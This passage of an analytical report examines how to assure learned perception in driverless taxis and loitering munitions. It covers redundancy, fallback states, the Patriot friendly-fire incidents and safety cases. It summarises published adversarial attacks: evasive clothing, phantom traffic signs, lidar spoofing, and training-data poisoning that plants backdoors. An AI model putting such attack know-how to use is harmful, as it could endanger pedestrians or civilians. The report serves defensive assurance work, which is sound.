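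Measuring the overlap between the channels' misses takes as much driving as testing the combined system directly, as Butler and Finelli found for independently written programs. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of the first channel's misses are shared, the developer needs to observe about 300 of them and find none that are shared. If the channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000, that takes about three million encounters with pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combining different perception systems generally improves reliability, but it is difficult to show by how much.

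Having two channels also gives the taxi more false alarms, because either one can stop it. If each channel brakes unnecessarily once every 1,000 miles, the taxi will do so about once every 500 miles.

A munition with two detection channels should strike only if both report a valid target. This reduces unintended engagements but misses more targets. If each channel detects 95 per cent of targets and their misses are independent, they will both detect the same target about 90 per cent of the time. Two cameras that classify vehicles by shape may both mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. A channel that detects military radio signals is less likely to make the same mistake.

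### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of guard checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. If it does not, the taxi can slow down and the munition can hold fire. The usual measure of such a guard is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, which would be 50 per cent if it were guessing.

In 2023 Jingyang Zhang and colleagues published version 1.5 of OpenOOD, a benchmark that compares many of these detectors on the same images. For networks trained on ImageNet, the best detectors reached about 96 per cent when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 80 per cent when the images showed objects similar to those in the training data. The second figure matters more here because a farm trailer that looks like a rocket launcher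 is a greater danger than a close-up of tree bark.

A detector of unfamiliar images can score well in research and still be useless on a driverless taxi, whose camera takes many images a second. Researchers often report results at the threshold where the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images. At ten images a second, it would then reject an ordinary scene every two seconds on average. The developer must either set a much more tolerant threshold, which lets more unfamiliar images through, or require several rejections in a row. A detector can also reject a person the system needs to detect, as happened with a construction worker in tests of SMIRK, the simulated braking system.

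These detectors also flag unfamiliar scenes rather than the network's errors, which are what matter. A network can misread a familiar scene, such as a person in dark clothes at dusk, and still read an unfamiliar one correctly.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an approach that makes more use of how observations change over time. The perception system predicts what the sensors should report next and compares the prediction with what they do report. A large difference is a "surprise" that a slower, more careful process has to resolve. If a tracked vehicle suddenly vanishes, that process might infer that something undetected is hiding it, such as a white lorry against pale clouds, and make the car change lanes. An object that changes from vehicle to bicycle several times in three seconds would also be a surprise, even if each image looked ordinary on its own. The assurance for such a system would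 still be weak, but the system could reduce how often the emergency brake has to act.

### A safe state for a munition

A driverless taxi can usually pull over, but a loitering munition has no state that is safe everywhere, because it is in the air with explosives on board and limited fuel.

| Fallback | Where it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the dive and climb away | Before the munition is too low to pull out | It remains armed and has to end its flight somewhere |
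| Loiter and wait for instructions | While fuel lasts and the radio link works | It may run out of fuel, or be shot down over a village |
| Disarm and crash | Over empty ground | A child or an enemy soldier may find the explosives |
| Self-destruct in the air | Over water or empty ground | Fragments fall on whatever is below |

These fallbacks work best in sequence. The munition aborts, loiters while it requests instructions, and keeps enough fuel to reach a crash site that the operators chose before launch. Each step has a last possible moment, like Safeguard's terminate boundary. A munition that dives at 50 metres a second and needs three seconds to pull out must abort at least 150 metres from the target, before its camera gets the clearest view.

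A munition's guard can keep the warhead disarmed until every condition is met, so if the guard breaks, the warhead can remain disarmed. A driverless taxi's guard lacks this advantage because it must act to prevent harm.

A time limit is the easiest condition to enforce, because the guard needs only a clock. To enforce an area limit, the guard must know where the munition is, and armies routinely jam satellite navigation. Suppose the munition's estimate of its position drifts by 50 metres a minute without a signal. After 20 minutes the error could be a kilometre, so the guard must forbid attacks within a kilometre of the boundary. In a square search area five kilometres across, the munition could then attack in only 9 of the 25 square kilometres.

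Limits on time and area reduce the danger even though the clock and navigation unit that enforce them cannot recognise objects. If a recogniser wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets, independently of one another, a munition that passes 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one. If tighter limits reduce that to ten vehicles, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent. But the limits do not protect a family that drives into the area during the permitted hour. American policy already requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator.

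A guard can enforce limits on the type of target only when the type can be identified from a simple measurement, such as the frequency of a radar transmitter, the speed of an incoming missile or the length of a vehicle. It would need its own recogniser to tell a rocket launcher from a grain lorry.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Speed and flight path are not always enough to identify a missile. During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft that its software had classified as missiles. It classified a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. It classified an American fighter returning to its carrier as a ballistic missile. The three men aboard the two aircraft died. In a third incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. Fox News'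 *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked that aircraft first.

The Patriot did not use a learned model, but it had human supervisors, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, examined why they had not prevented the shootdowns. The system's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained the operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

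The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so two wrong shootdowns amount to an error rate of around one in a million or lower. But two of the eleven targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. An operator who saw the system identify an incoming missile therefore had good reason to trust it most of the time, but much less than the low error rate suggested.

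The operators also had little independent information. Their screens showed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries had weak links to other radars. The Register (2004) reported that Britain's defence ministry described the troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and without equipment that could have helped them identify the Tornado. For 12 years the army had trained Patriot officers mainly to watch for ballistic missiles. The army acknowledged in a briefing that some of the skills these officers needed to track aircraft "have atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

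In reliability terms, these operators were a second channel that shared most of its input with the first. They could still catch an error that looked absurd on the screen, but not one that looked like an ordinary missile.

The incidents do not show that human supervisors are useless, because nobody has published how many wrong engagements Patriot operators stopped. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but that would take time, which a battery under heavy missile attack may not have. Speed is also a growing concern with newer systems. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

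ASTM's practice allows a person to serve as the fallback, and its coverage rule is a good test of that arrangement. The developer would have to show that the supervisor can notice and correct a failure in every condition where the system operates. Uber's operator would have failed this test, because the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less than human reaction time. A munition operator with two seconds to look at the recogniser's own blurred picture would also fail.

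An army can measure how often operators approve false targets before it relies on them. During exercises, it can insert false targets among the real ones, at random and without warning, and count the approvals. If operators reject all of 299 independently chosen false targets, the army can claim with 95 per cent confidence that they approve fewer than 1 per cent of such targets under those conditions. The exercise must reproduce the time pressure, tiredness and long run of correct identifications that come before a wrong one, or the operators will be more alert than they would be in a war.

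## Security when someone tries to make the model fail

An army that inserts false targets into an exercise at random learns how often its operators approve a typical one, but an enemy will deliberately look for cases that cause errors. Suppose the one natural scene in 1,000 that a munition's recogniser misreads is a rocket launcher with a striped tarpaulin over its cab. This weakness hardly matters in ordinary use, but once the enemy discovers it, they can put a striped tarpaulin on every launcher and the recogniser will miss them all.

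Testing estimates the overall failure rate, Σ πₛ pₛ, for one mix of situations. An attacker changes the shares πₛ, putting as much weight as possible on the situation *s* with the highest failure probability *p*ₛ. If producing situation *s* costs *c(s)* and the attacker can spend *B*, the figure that matters is

max pₛ over all s with c(s) ≤ B.

A million miles driven without a failure are weak evidence of how often a car would fail in the worst situation an attacker could create, because that situation may never have come up. How bad the worst situation is depends on what the attacker can do, so a security claim has to state limits on the attacker. For an autonomous munition, the claim might be that a team with one month, a captured munition and locally available materials can make this type of munition strike a protected vehicle in at most one out of 100 attempts.

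The army can test such a claim by paying people to attack the munition. If ten teams each spend a month and all fail, the army can say with 95 per cent confidence only that another such team would succeed less than 26 per cent of the time, using the same calculation as for clean launches. To get below 10 per cent, 29 teams would all have to fail. The calculation assumes that the teams are independent, but they have probably read the same papers. A technique published next year could also make the result obsolete.

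### Attacks on inputs, data and suppliers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a widely used classification of attacks on learned models. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by when they happen, what they damage (availability, integrity or privacy), what the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows. The table gives examples of the main types for the taxi and the munition.

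| Attack | Taxi's pedestrian detector | Munition's target recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input or object | A printed pattern hides a person | Paint or netting hides a launcher |
| Deceived sensor | A laser removes a parked car from the lidar data | A heater imitates a running engine |
| Poisoned training data | The detector learns to overlook people with a certain umbrella | The recogniser learns to ignore vehicles with a certain marking |
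| Model theft | An attacker copies the detector and practises on the copy | An enemy recovers a dud and practises on it |
| Tampered supplier | A bought-in network arrives with a hidden weakness | The same, possibly through a subcontractor |
| Slow input | Detections arrive too late to brake | The recogniser is still computing when the munition passes |

NIST calls the first type evasion. It treats lidar and infrared data as images, so deceiving a sensor usually counts as evasion too.

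Poisoning is difficult to detect when it creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers have used physical objects such as sunglasses as triggers. A test on held-back images will miss the backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger. Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger, but they generally assume it has a fixed pattern. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

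Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection. Recent attacks that use only the model's outputs typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attack designed on one network often works on another. An attacker who recovers an unexploded munition can run those queries in a laboratory, with no risk of discovery.

### Clothing that hides the wearer

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made a shirt and trousers to hide the wearer from visible-light and thermal cameras at the same time. They ran tests with five volunteers, indoors and outdoors, from every side and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. In 5,220 pairs of images, the detectors missed people in the special clothing 71 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 14 per cent for people in ordinary clothes.

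The result weakens the case for using two kinds of camera as independent channels. A visible-light network missed 9.4 per cent of people in ordinary clothes, and a thermal network missed 11.6 per cent. If those misses were independent, both networks would miss the same person in about 1 per cent of images. When people wore the special clothing, the networks missed 61.2 and 64.4 per cent of them, so even with independent misses both would miss the wearer in about 39 per cent of images. Networks that combined the two kinds of image missed the wearer more often, 74 to 79 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues also tried eight published defences, and the clothing still succeeded at least 70 per cent of the time.

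They counted a person as detected only if the confidence score reached 0.6, so a taxi that acts on lower scores would miss fewer people. They also designed the clothing with full knowledge of the main detectors, but in simulation one design fooled four kinds of detector it was not made for, with success rates between 76 and 99 per cent.

A taxi also takes many images of each person. If it took ten images a second and had a 71 per cent chance of missing the person in each one, independently of the others, it would miss them for a whole second only about 3 per cent of the time. But real misses are likely to come in runs, because a pattern that works at one angle and distance will usually work in the next image too.

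Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, made clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage. In digital tests with street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and darkness, it hid the wearer from a range of detectors 86.2 per cent of the time on average. The real clothing also worked when tested at various distances and angles and against different backgrounds. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, and the clothing has an obvious military use in hiding soldiers from drones. Some companies also sell patterned clothes to people who want to avoid surveillance cameras, and such clothes could unintentionally hide the wearer from a driverless car when crossing a road.

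### Hiding a sign and inventing one

Commercial cars have proved harder to fool than research models, at least when the attacker is trying to hide a sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from brands that sell well in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect, though an attack worked every time against certain functions. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

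One probable reason for the low overall rate is that these cars remember a sign, once they have recognised it, until they have driven past it. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, one success is enough. If an attack works with probability *q* at each of *n* independent moments, its overall chance of success is

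qⁿ for hiding a sign, and 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ for inventing one.

Over 20 such moments, a hiding attack with a 90 per cent chance of working at each one has only a 12 per cent chance of succeeding overall. An attack that invents a sign has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding overall, even if its chance at each moment is only 10 per cent.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made images that look like advertisements or graffiti to people but that a neural network classifies as traffic signs. The images fooled the sign recognition of two leading car brands 97 per cent of the time, and their average success rate across a wider set of physical tests was 83.3 per cent. In a driving simulator, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

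If the taxi's tracker remembers people, it is harder to hide a pedestrian from it but easier to create a phantom one. If a munition strikes the first vehicle it flags, one wrong detection is enough to send it into a decoy or a bus. Its developer can instead require a detection in 20 consecutive images before it strikes. A false target must then fool the recogniser 20 times in a row, but a real launcher escapes if it avoids detection once. This rule is sensible when a wrong strike is worse than a missed target, but it also helps the enemy protect its launchers.

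### Removing a car from the lidar data

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so an attacker can interfere with it by sending other pulses at the sensor. Earlier experiments had done this from no more than 15 metres away, against sensors that were stationary or moving slowly. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built equipment that could aim at a car's lidar from 110 metres away while the car travelled at 60 kilometres an hour. It removed objects from the lidar data at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance. In a separate trial, a car controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware crashed into a mock-up of a parked car that it had failed to detect.

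The tests assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. Some newer lidars encode their pulses so that they can recognise their own reflections, but a modified attack still worked on them. An attacker may not need a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to create phantom obstacles or conceal real ones, which disrupted Autoware's object detection and led to hazardous driving.

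An attack that removes an object from a car's lidar data does not always cause a crash. The review *SoK* (2025) traces how the effects of such attacks spread through the car's software. To cause a collision, the attacker generally has to keep up the interference at close range, and the software that merges the sensor data has to give more weight to the lidar than to the cameras.

An attacker can defeat the guards that protect a driverless taxi from its own network's mistakes. A guard that brakes for any solid object in the lidar data cannot protect a pedestrian whom an attacker has erased from those data. If the guard also used radar, the attacker would have another sensor to deceive. How much this helps depends on how much harder it is to deceive both sensors at once. The developer cannot learn that from how often the two fail together in ordinary traffic.

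### Accuracy under attack

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and add the altered images, correctly labelled, to its training data. Another is to prove that the network is locally robust. The figures below come from some of the strongest published results and from the certified network described earlier.

| Images and allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Basis |
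|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | Tested |
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Proved |
| ImageNet, each value by 4/255 | 78.9% | 59.6% | Tested |
| ImageNet, a square patch covering 2% of the image | 83.9% | 62.1% | Proved |

The first result is from Brian Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, the third from Chang Liu and colleagues in 2023, and the fourth from Chong Xiang and colleagues in 2022. Progress since then appears slow. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) found 98 attack-resistant models in the public ranking RobustBench for the setting in the first row, none newer than 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that accuracy in that setting would level off at about 90 per cent however large the network, partly because people can't recognise the original class in some of the altered images either.

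A model's robustness score can fall as soon as somebody finds a better attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a re-examination of more than 50 defended models in which many of the published scores were more than ten percentage points too high. It also cites a comparison of 16 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When judged by their worst results across all attack types and strengths, the models did worse than random guessing. A network that resists small changes to every pixel may have no resistance to a rotation or a change of colour. Methods for detecting attacks have also been defeated, ten of them by two researchers in a single study that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

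Proved scores cannot fall in this way, but the changes they cover are small. In randomised smoothing, a program classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method in 2022 to certify 71 per cent of ImageNet pictures against any change whose total size, the square root of the summed squares, is at most 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in such a picture, alters each value by a third of one brightness step. A printed pattern that alters 1,000 values by half the brightness range has a total size of about 16.

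The patch result is closer to a physical attack, since it holds for any pattern the attacker prints within the square. But camouflage clothing covers most of the person, and no proof can guarantee detection once the attacker controls the appearance of every visible part of the person.

### How security standards grade an attack

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard on cybersecurity for road vehicles, uses the feasibility of an attack in place of the frequency of a fault. The developer lists what needs protecting, works out how someone could attack it, and rates the possible harm. An informative annex suggests scoring feasibility by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

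Here is how an assessor might score a pattern that hides people from the taxi's detector, before and after somebody publishes it.

| Factor | Inventing the pattern | Copying a published one |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the taxi | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
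| Total and feasibility | 23, low | 0, high |

Publishing the attack raises its feasibility from low to high, even though the taxi has not changed. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software has the same effect, but the manufacturer can usually fix the code so that the published attack no longer works.

Such ratings also depend heavily on the assessor. Pavlitska and colleagues applied the standard's method to a car's perception network. They rated the feasibility of attacking it with a deceptive sticker on a vehicle as medium, because the attacker has to get close. They rated the feasibility of poisoning its training data as high, calling it "easy injection". That rating may be right for a company that downloads its images, but it seems too high for one that films and labels its own.

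The points come from the evaluation method of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The developer states what the product protects and against whom, and an independent laboratory tries to break it. A product passes the most demanding of the five levels of vulnerability analysis only if the laboratory finds no workable attack that scores below 25. This is the closest existing standard to a limit on the attacker's effort, and an army could apply it to a recogniser. The recogniser would probably fail at that level, because researchers often fool such models with public knowledge and standard equipment. The higher grades of certification also require the developer to trace security functions through the design to the code. The safety standards require similar tracing, which is equally impractical for a network's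 weights.

UN Regulation 155 makes vehicle cybersecurity a condition of approval in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. In the European Union it has covered new types of car since July 2022 and nearly all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer must have a certified management system for finding and treating cyber risks, monitor attacks on its vehicles, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The annex of threats includes manipulating what a sensor measures, though its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The regulation sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

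Guidance written for AI is more specific about data. Under a British code of practice from January 2025, developers should document where their data came from and test for attacks specific to AI. They should also treat a major update as a new model, evaluate its security again, and have contingency plans for cases where no update is possible. The European standards body ETSI based its own requirements on this code. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners advised organisations to track the origin of training data and use digital signatures to detect changes.

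The American directive on autonomous weapons requires testing to show that they work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. That is the right requirement for a recogniser, but it doesn't specify how capable the adversaries in the test should be. Progress on ordinary cybersecurity has also been uneven. The thesis *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain* (van de Pol, 2021) quotes a 2018 finding by American government auditors that the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of weapons designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity. Under a non-binding UN principle from 2019, states that develop autonomous weapons should consider safeguards against "hacking or data spoofing".

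Much of this suits a learned model, but the last two steps in the table do not.

| Step | Fit with a learned model |
|---|---|
| List what needs protecting | Good, if the list includes training data, labels and weights |
| Rate the feasibility of each attack | Good, but a new publication can change the rating overnight |
| Sign files, restrict access, check suppliers | Good, since weights are a file like any other |
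| Pay an independent team to attack the system | Good, for a stated amount of effort and knowledge |
| Trace security functions to the code | Poor, because no weight has a stated purpose |
| Record a flaw, patch it and close the entry | Poor, because the flaw has no single location |

Adding a missing length check to a program stops every attack that relied on its absence, but after a developer retrains a detector on pictures of one deceptive shirt, the attacker can design another shirt against the new detector. Retraining may still make the next attack harder. Developers should measure how much harder, and keep the entry open in the meantime.

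### Camouflage, decoys and school buses

The law of war permits camouflage and decoys, and armies used both long before neural networks. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden models of American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. Those decoys fooled people, and a recogniser trained on the shape and heat of a launcher will also flag a good copy, which the enemy can build without knowing the model's weights. If the recogniser flags copies as readily as originals and there are four copies for every launcher, four in five strikes will hit decoys. This wastes munitions and can kill civilians if the enemy has put the decoy in a farmyard.

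Most attacks in practice may be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, which had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 of these as deliberate attempts at evasion, in which the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimised patterns. Soldiers are likely to use similarly simple methods, such as covering a target with a tarpaulin. A developer who tests only against the patterns in research papers could miss these simple attacks.

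In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) raise a worse possibility, that someone could make a weapon strike its own side or a protected object. The title refers to an experiment in which tiny changes to a picture of a school bus made a network classify it as an ostrich. A munition that made this mistake would not attack the bus. The dangerous error is to mistake a harmless object for a target. Another of their examples, a turtle that a network classified as a rifle, shows that harmless objects can be made to look like weapons.

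A government that wanted to discredit its enemy might have both a reason to make a civilian bus look like a military target to the enemy's drone and access to the bus. A pattern on the roof would be visible to the drone but not to the passengers. There is no well-documented case of this in war. Still, the sign experiments suggest that making a model detect an object that isn't there is easier than hiding a real one, so a developer should include both altered civilian vehicles and disguised launchers in the hostile tests.

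Amoroso and colleagues argue that no patch exists for these weaknesses because they are inherent in deep learning, so a human operator must remain as a fail-safe. Their argument is strong for deceptive patterns, since a person would still recognize a bus with an odd pattern on its roof. It is weaker for decoys, which were originally designed to fool people, and for operators who see only a blurred infrared image. Even then, the attacker has to fool both the network and the operator with the same object, which is usually harder than fooling either alone.

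Showing the operator explanations of the network's output may not help. Amoroso and colleagues describe a slightly altered picture of a truck. The network still classified it correctly, but its explanation module attributed the classification entirely to the cloudy sky. An attacker could use the same method to produce a convincing explanation for a false target. The operator needs a separate source of information, such as a second drone or a radio intercept.

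### When safety and security conflict

Suppose somebody publishes a pattern that hides people from the taxi's detector. The company can retrain the detector in two days, but checking that the new version is safe takes six weeks. Security engineers want to release the new version at once, while safety engineers point out that retraining may have made it worse at detecting wheelchairs. The conflict would be milder for a flaw in the brake controller's code, because the team could trace which functions the fix affects and retest those.

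Waiting is better if few people are likely to use the pattern, and releasing early is better if an attack is already under way and the quick tests look good. The company can estimate the new detector's errors from data, but it largely has to guess the number of attackers. It would do better to prepare a third option, such as a lower speed limit or a smaller service area, and have it checked before anyone needs it. The taxis could then keep running more cautiously during the six weeks.

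Safety and security can also conflict over when to shut down. A security engineer may want a computer to stop as soon as it detects tampering, but a taxi that stops on a level crossing creates a new hazard. Attackers can also exploit a safe state that is easy to trigger. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The taxis were right to stop, because they could not identify the object, but someone could have used the same method to stop several taxis and block a street to ambulances.

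Aborting when something seems wrong protects civilians, but it also lets the enemy defeat the munition by making something seem wrong. The enemy could also attack the abort command itself, or any power the supplier keeps to disable the model. If the munition accepts only commands with a valid cryptographic key, an expired key could prevent an operator from calling off a strike, but if it accepts any abort command, the enemy can send one. Designers can require strict checks for commands that arm the warhead or change the target and looser checks for those that abort. The easiest command to forge would then be an abort, which would waste a munition rather than kill someone.

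Joint analysis is meant to expose such conflicts before the design is fixed. Pavlitska and colleagues start by giving both teams the same description of the system. The safety team lists hazards and grades them by severity, exposure and controllability, while the security team lists threats and grades them by impact and feasibility. They then compare the resulting goals, some of which coincide. For example, a detector that is too slow is a hazard on a crowded street, and an attacker could cause the same delay with flickering lights, so a strict time limit on each detection addresses both the hazard and the attack.

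The workflow has no rule for choosing between goals that conflict. Ratings on one scale also cannot be converted to the other, because exposure measures how often a situation arises by itself, and an attacker can make a rare situation common. Safety engineers who graded a hazard low because it needs an unusual combination of events should therefore review it again whenever the security team finds an easy way to produce that combination.

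## Safety cases and keeping them true after an update

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless taxi, hazard lists, test results, proofs, guards and attack trials each support part of that argument. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The format suits a learned model because the developer can use any relevant evidence, even if the model has no formal specification.

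### A small case for the pedestrian detector

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test log. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, if correct, supports the claim.

Suppose the main claim is that, in daytime driving on approved streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour, the detector loses a visible pedestrian within 50 metres for half a second or longer in at most one encounter in 10,000. At top speed, the taxi could travel 7 metres in half a second. The limit applies separately to adults and children. Three lesser claims support the main claim.

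| Lesser claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Every taxi runs the network that the testers tested | At each start, the car computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights and stays parked if it differs from the tested release | Two different files almost never have the same fingerprint |
| The detector stayed within the limit in testing | 30,000 recorded encounters without a loss that long | By the rule of three, the rate is below one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence |
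| The recordings are a fair sample of the approved streets | A log of places, times and weather | The log matches the operational design domain |

A hostile reviewer might object to the claim about the tested network because the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on a different processor. The developer replies that the tests ran on the same type of computer the taxi uses, and the claim holds.

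The claim about a fair sample does not hold. The reviewer finds that only 60 of the 30,000 recorded encounters involve a child, and that in none of them does the child come out from behind a parked vehicle. Sixty encounters without a failure support an upper limit of only about 5 per cent on the failure rate, which is 500 times weaker than the main claim. A crash of the missing kind happened in January 2026, when a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, America's road safety regulator, is investigating. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 to under 6 miles an hour, so its detector may have worked well. The developer in the example has no evidence of how its own detector would perform in such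 a scene.

The developer can record thousands more encounters with children or keep the taxis away from schools at those hours. Until it does one of these, the main claim is unsupported for children, even if the average looks good.

### Topics without pass marks

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes UL 4600 as a guide to writing safety cases for fully automated vehicles. Philip Koopman wrote the original draft of the standard, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. The developer must write a safety case, have it independently assessed and keep it up to date while the vehicles are in service. Most of the standard is a list of topics for the case to address, including sensors, training data, maintenance and other road users. The topics range from mandatory to recommended, and the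 developer must justify leaving out any of the more important ones.

UL 4600 sets no minimum number of test miles and no maximum rate of missed pedestrians. A pass mark that suited a slow shuttle would be wrong for a motorway lorry, and developers could train their systems to pass a fixed test. But without pass marks, a developer can cover every topic on the standard's lists with weak arguments, so the result depends heavily on the assessor. The lists help most when a developer has forgotten something, because an assessor can quickly see which topics are missing.

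### Recording doubts

In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter method for safety cases, called Assurance 2.0. It allows only a few kinds of reasoning step, such as dividing a claim into parts, and the safety case's author has to justify each step with a side-claim. In the example, the step from recordings to real streets needs the side-claim that the recordings are a fair sample, and the reviewer challenged that claim.

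A defeater is a recorded doubt about a claim, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence in the safety case. Anyone reviewing the case can add one, and the team has to investigate it. If the doubt is mistaken, the team rebuts it with a short argument and supporting evidence. If it is justified, the team changes the system, gathers more evidence or weakens the claim. The team may also accept a doubt that it cannot resolve, but must explain why the remaining risk is small. The case is finished when nobody can name an unanswered doubt that would change the decision.

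Assurance 2.0 also asks how much better the evidence fits the claim than its opposite. One measure for evidence *E* and claim *C* is

log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ].

Suppose a detector gets through 100 encounters without failing. A detector that fails once in 10,000 encounters would do this 99 per cent of the time, and one that fails ten times as often would do it 90 per cent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.1 and its logarithm is close to zero, so the result is very weak evidence for the lower failure rate. A matching fingerprint, by contrast, is very strong evidence that two files are the same, because a match is almost certain if they are and almost impossible if they differ.

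The method preserves doubts that a team might otherwise forget, but somebody still has to think of them.

### Arguing for what the author already believes

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them already believe the system is safe and look for evidence to support that belief. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011. The best-known evidence comes from the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. BAE Systems completed a safety case for the aircraft in 2005. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died.

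Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". The review also blamed the independent adviser, QinetiQ, for approving work it had not properly checked.

In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues examined three other real safety arguments and found fallacies in them. Their study is reason enough to take the criticism seriously, but three arguments are too few to estimate how common the problem is. It also doesn't show that safety cases do worse than checklists, whose authors can be just as complacent.

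Leveson proposes that safety analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave recommended short "risk cases", written by people who know the aircraft rather than by outside consultants. Assurance 2.0 makes doubts a permanent part of the case. QinetiQ's role suggests that formal independence is not enough, so a developer should also test the reviewers by planting errors in the case, much as an army can test its operators with false targets. If reviewers find only 12 out of 20 planted errors, they have probably missed many of the real ones.

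### Which regulators require a case

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires a safety case and a safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185, covering cars, buses and lorries. Member countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation could not take effect before late December 2026.

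The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries that use a different UN agreement, including the United States. That text takes effect only through each country's rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the text's requirements, which include tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and reporting after deployment. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, both drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. An approval authority therefore has to judge arguments, which requires more expertise than checking a braking distance.

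In Britain, the Law Commissions recommended in 2022 that developers submit a safety case when they apply for authorisation. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the detailed requirements to regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Its non-binding code of practice for trials already asks companies to write a safety case and publish a shortened version.

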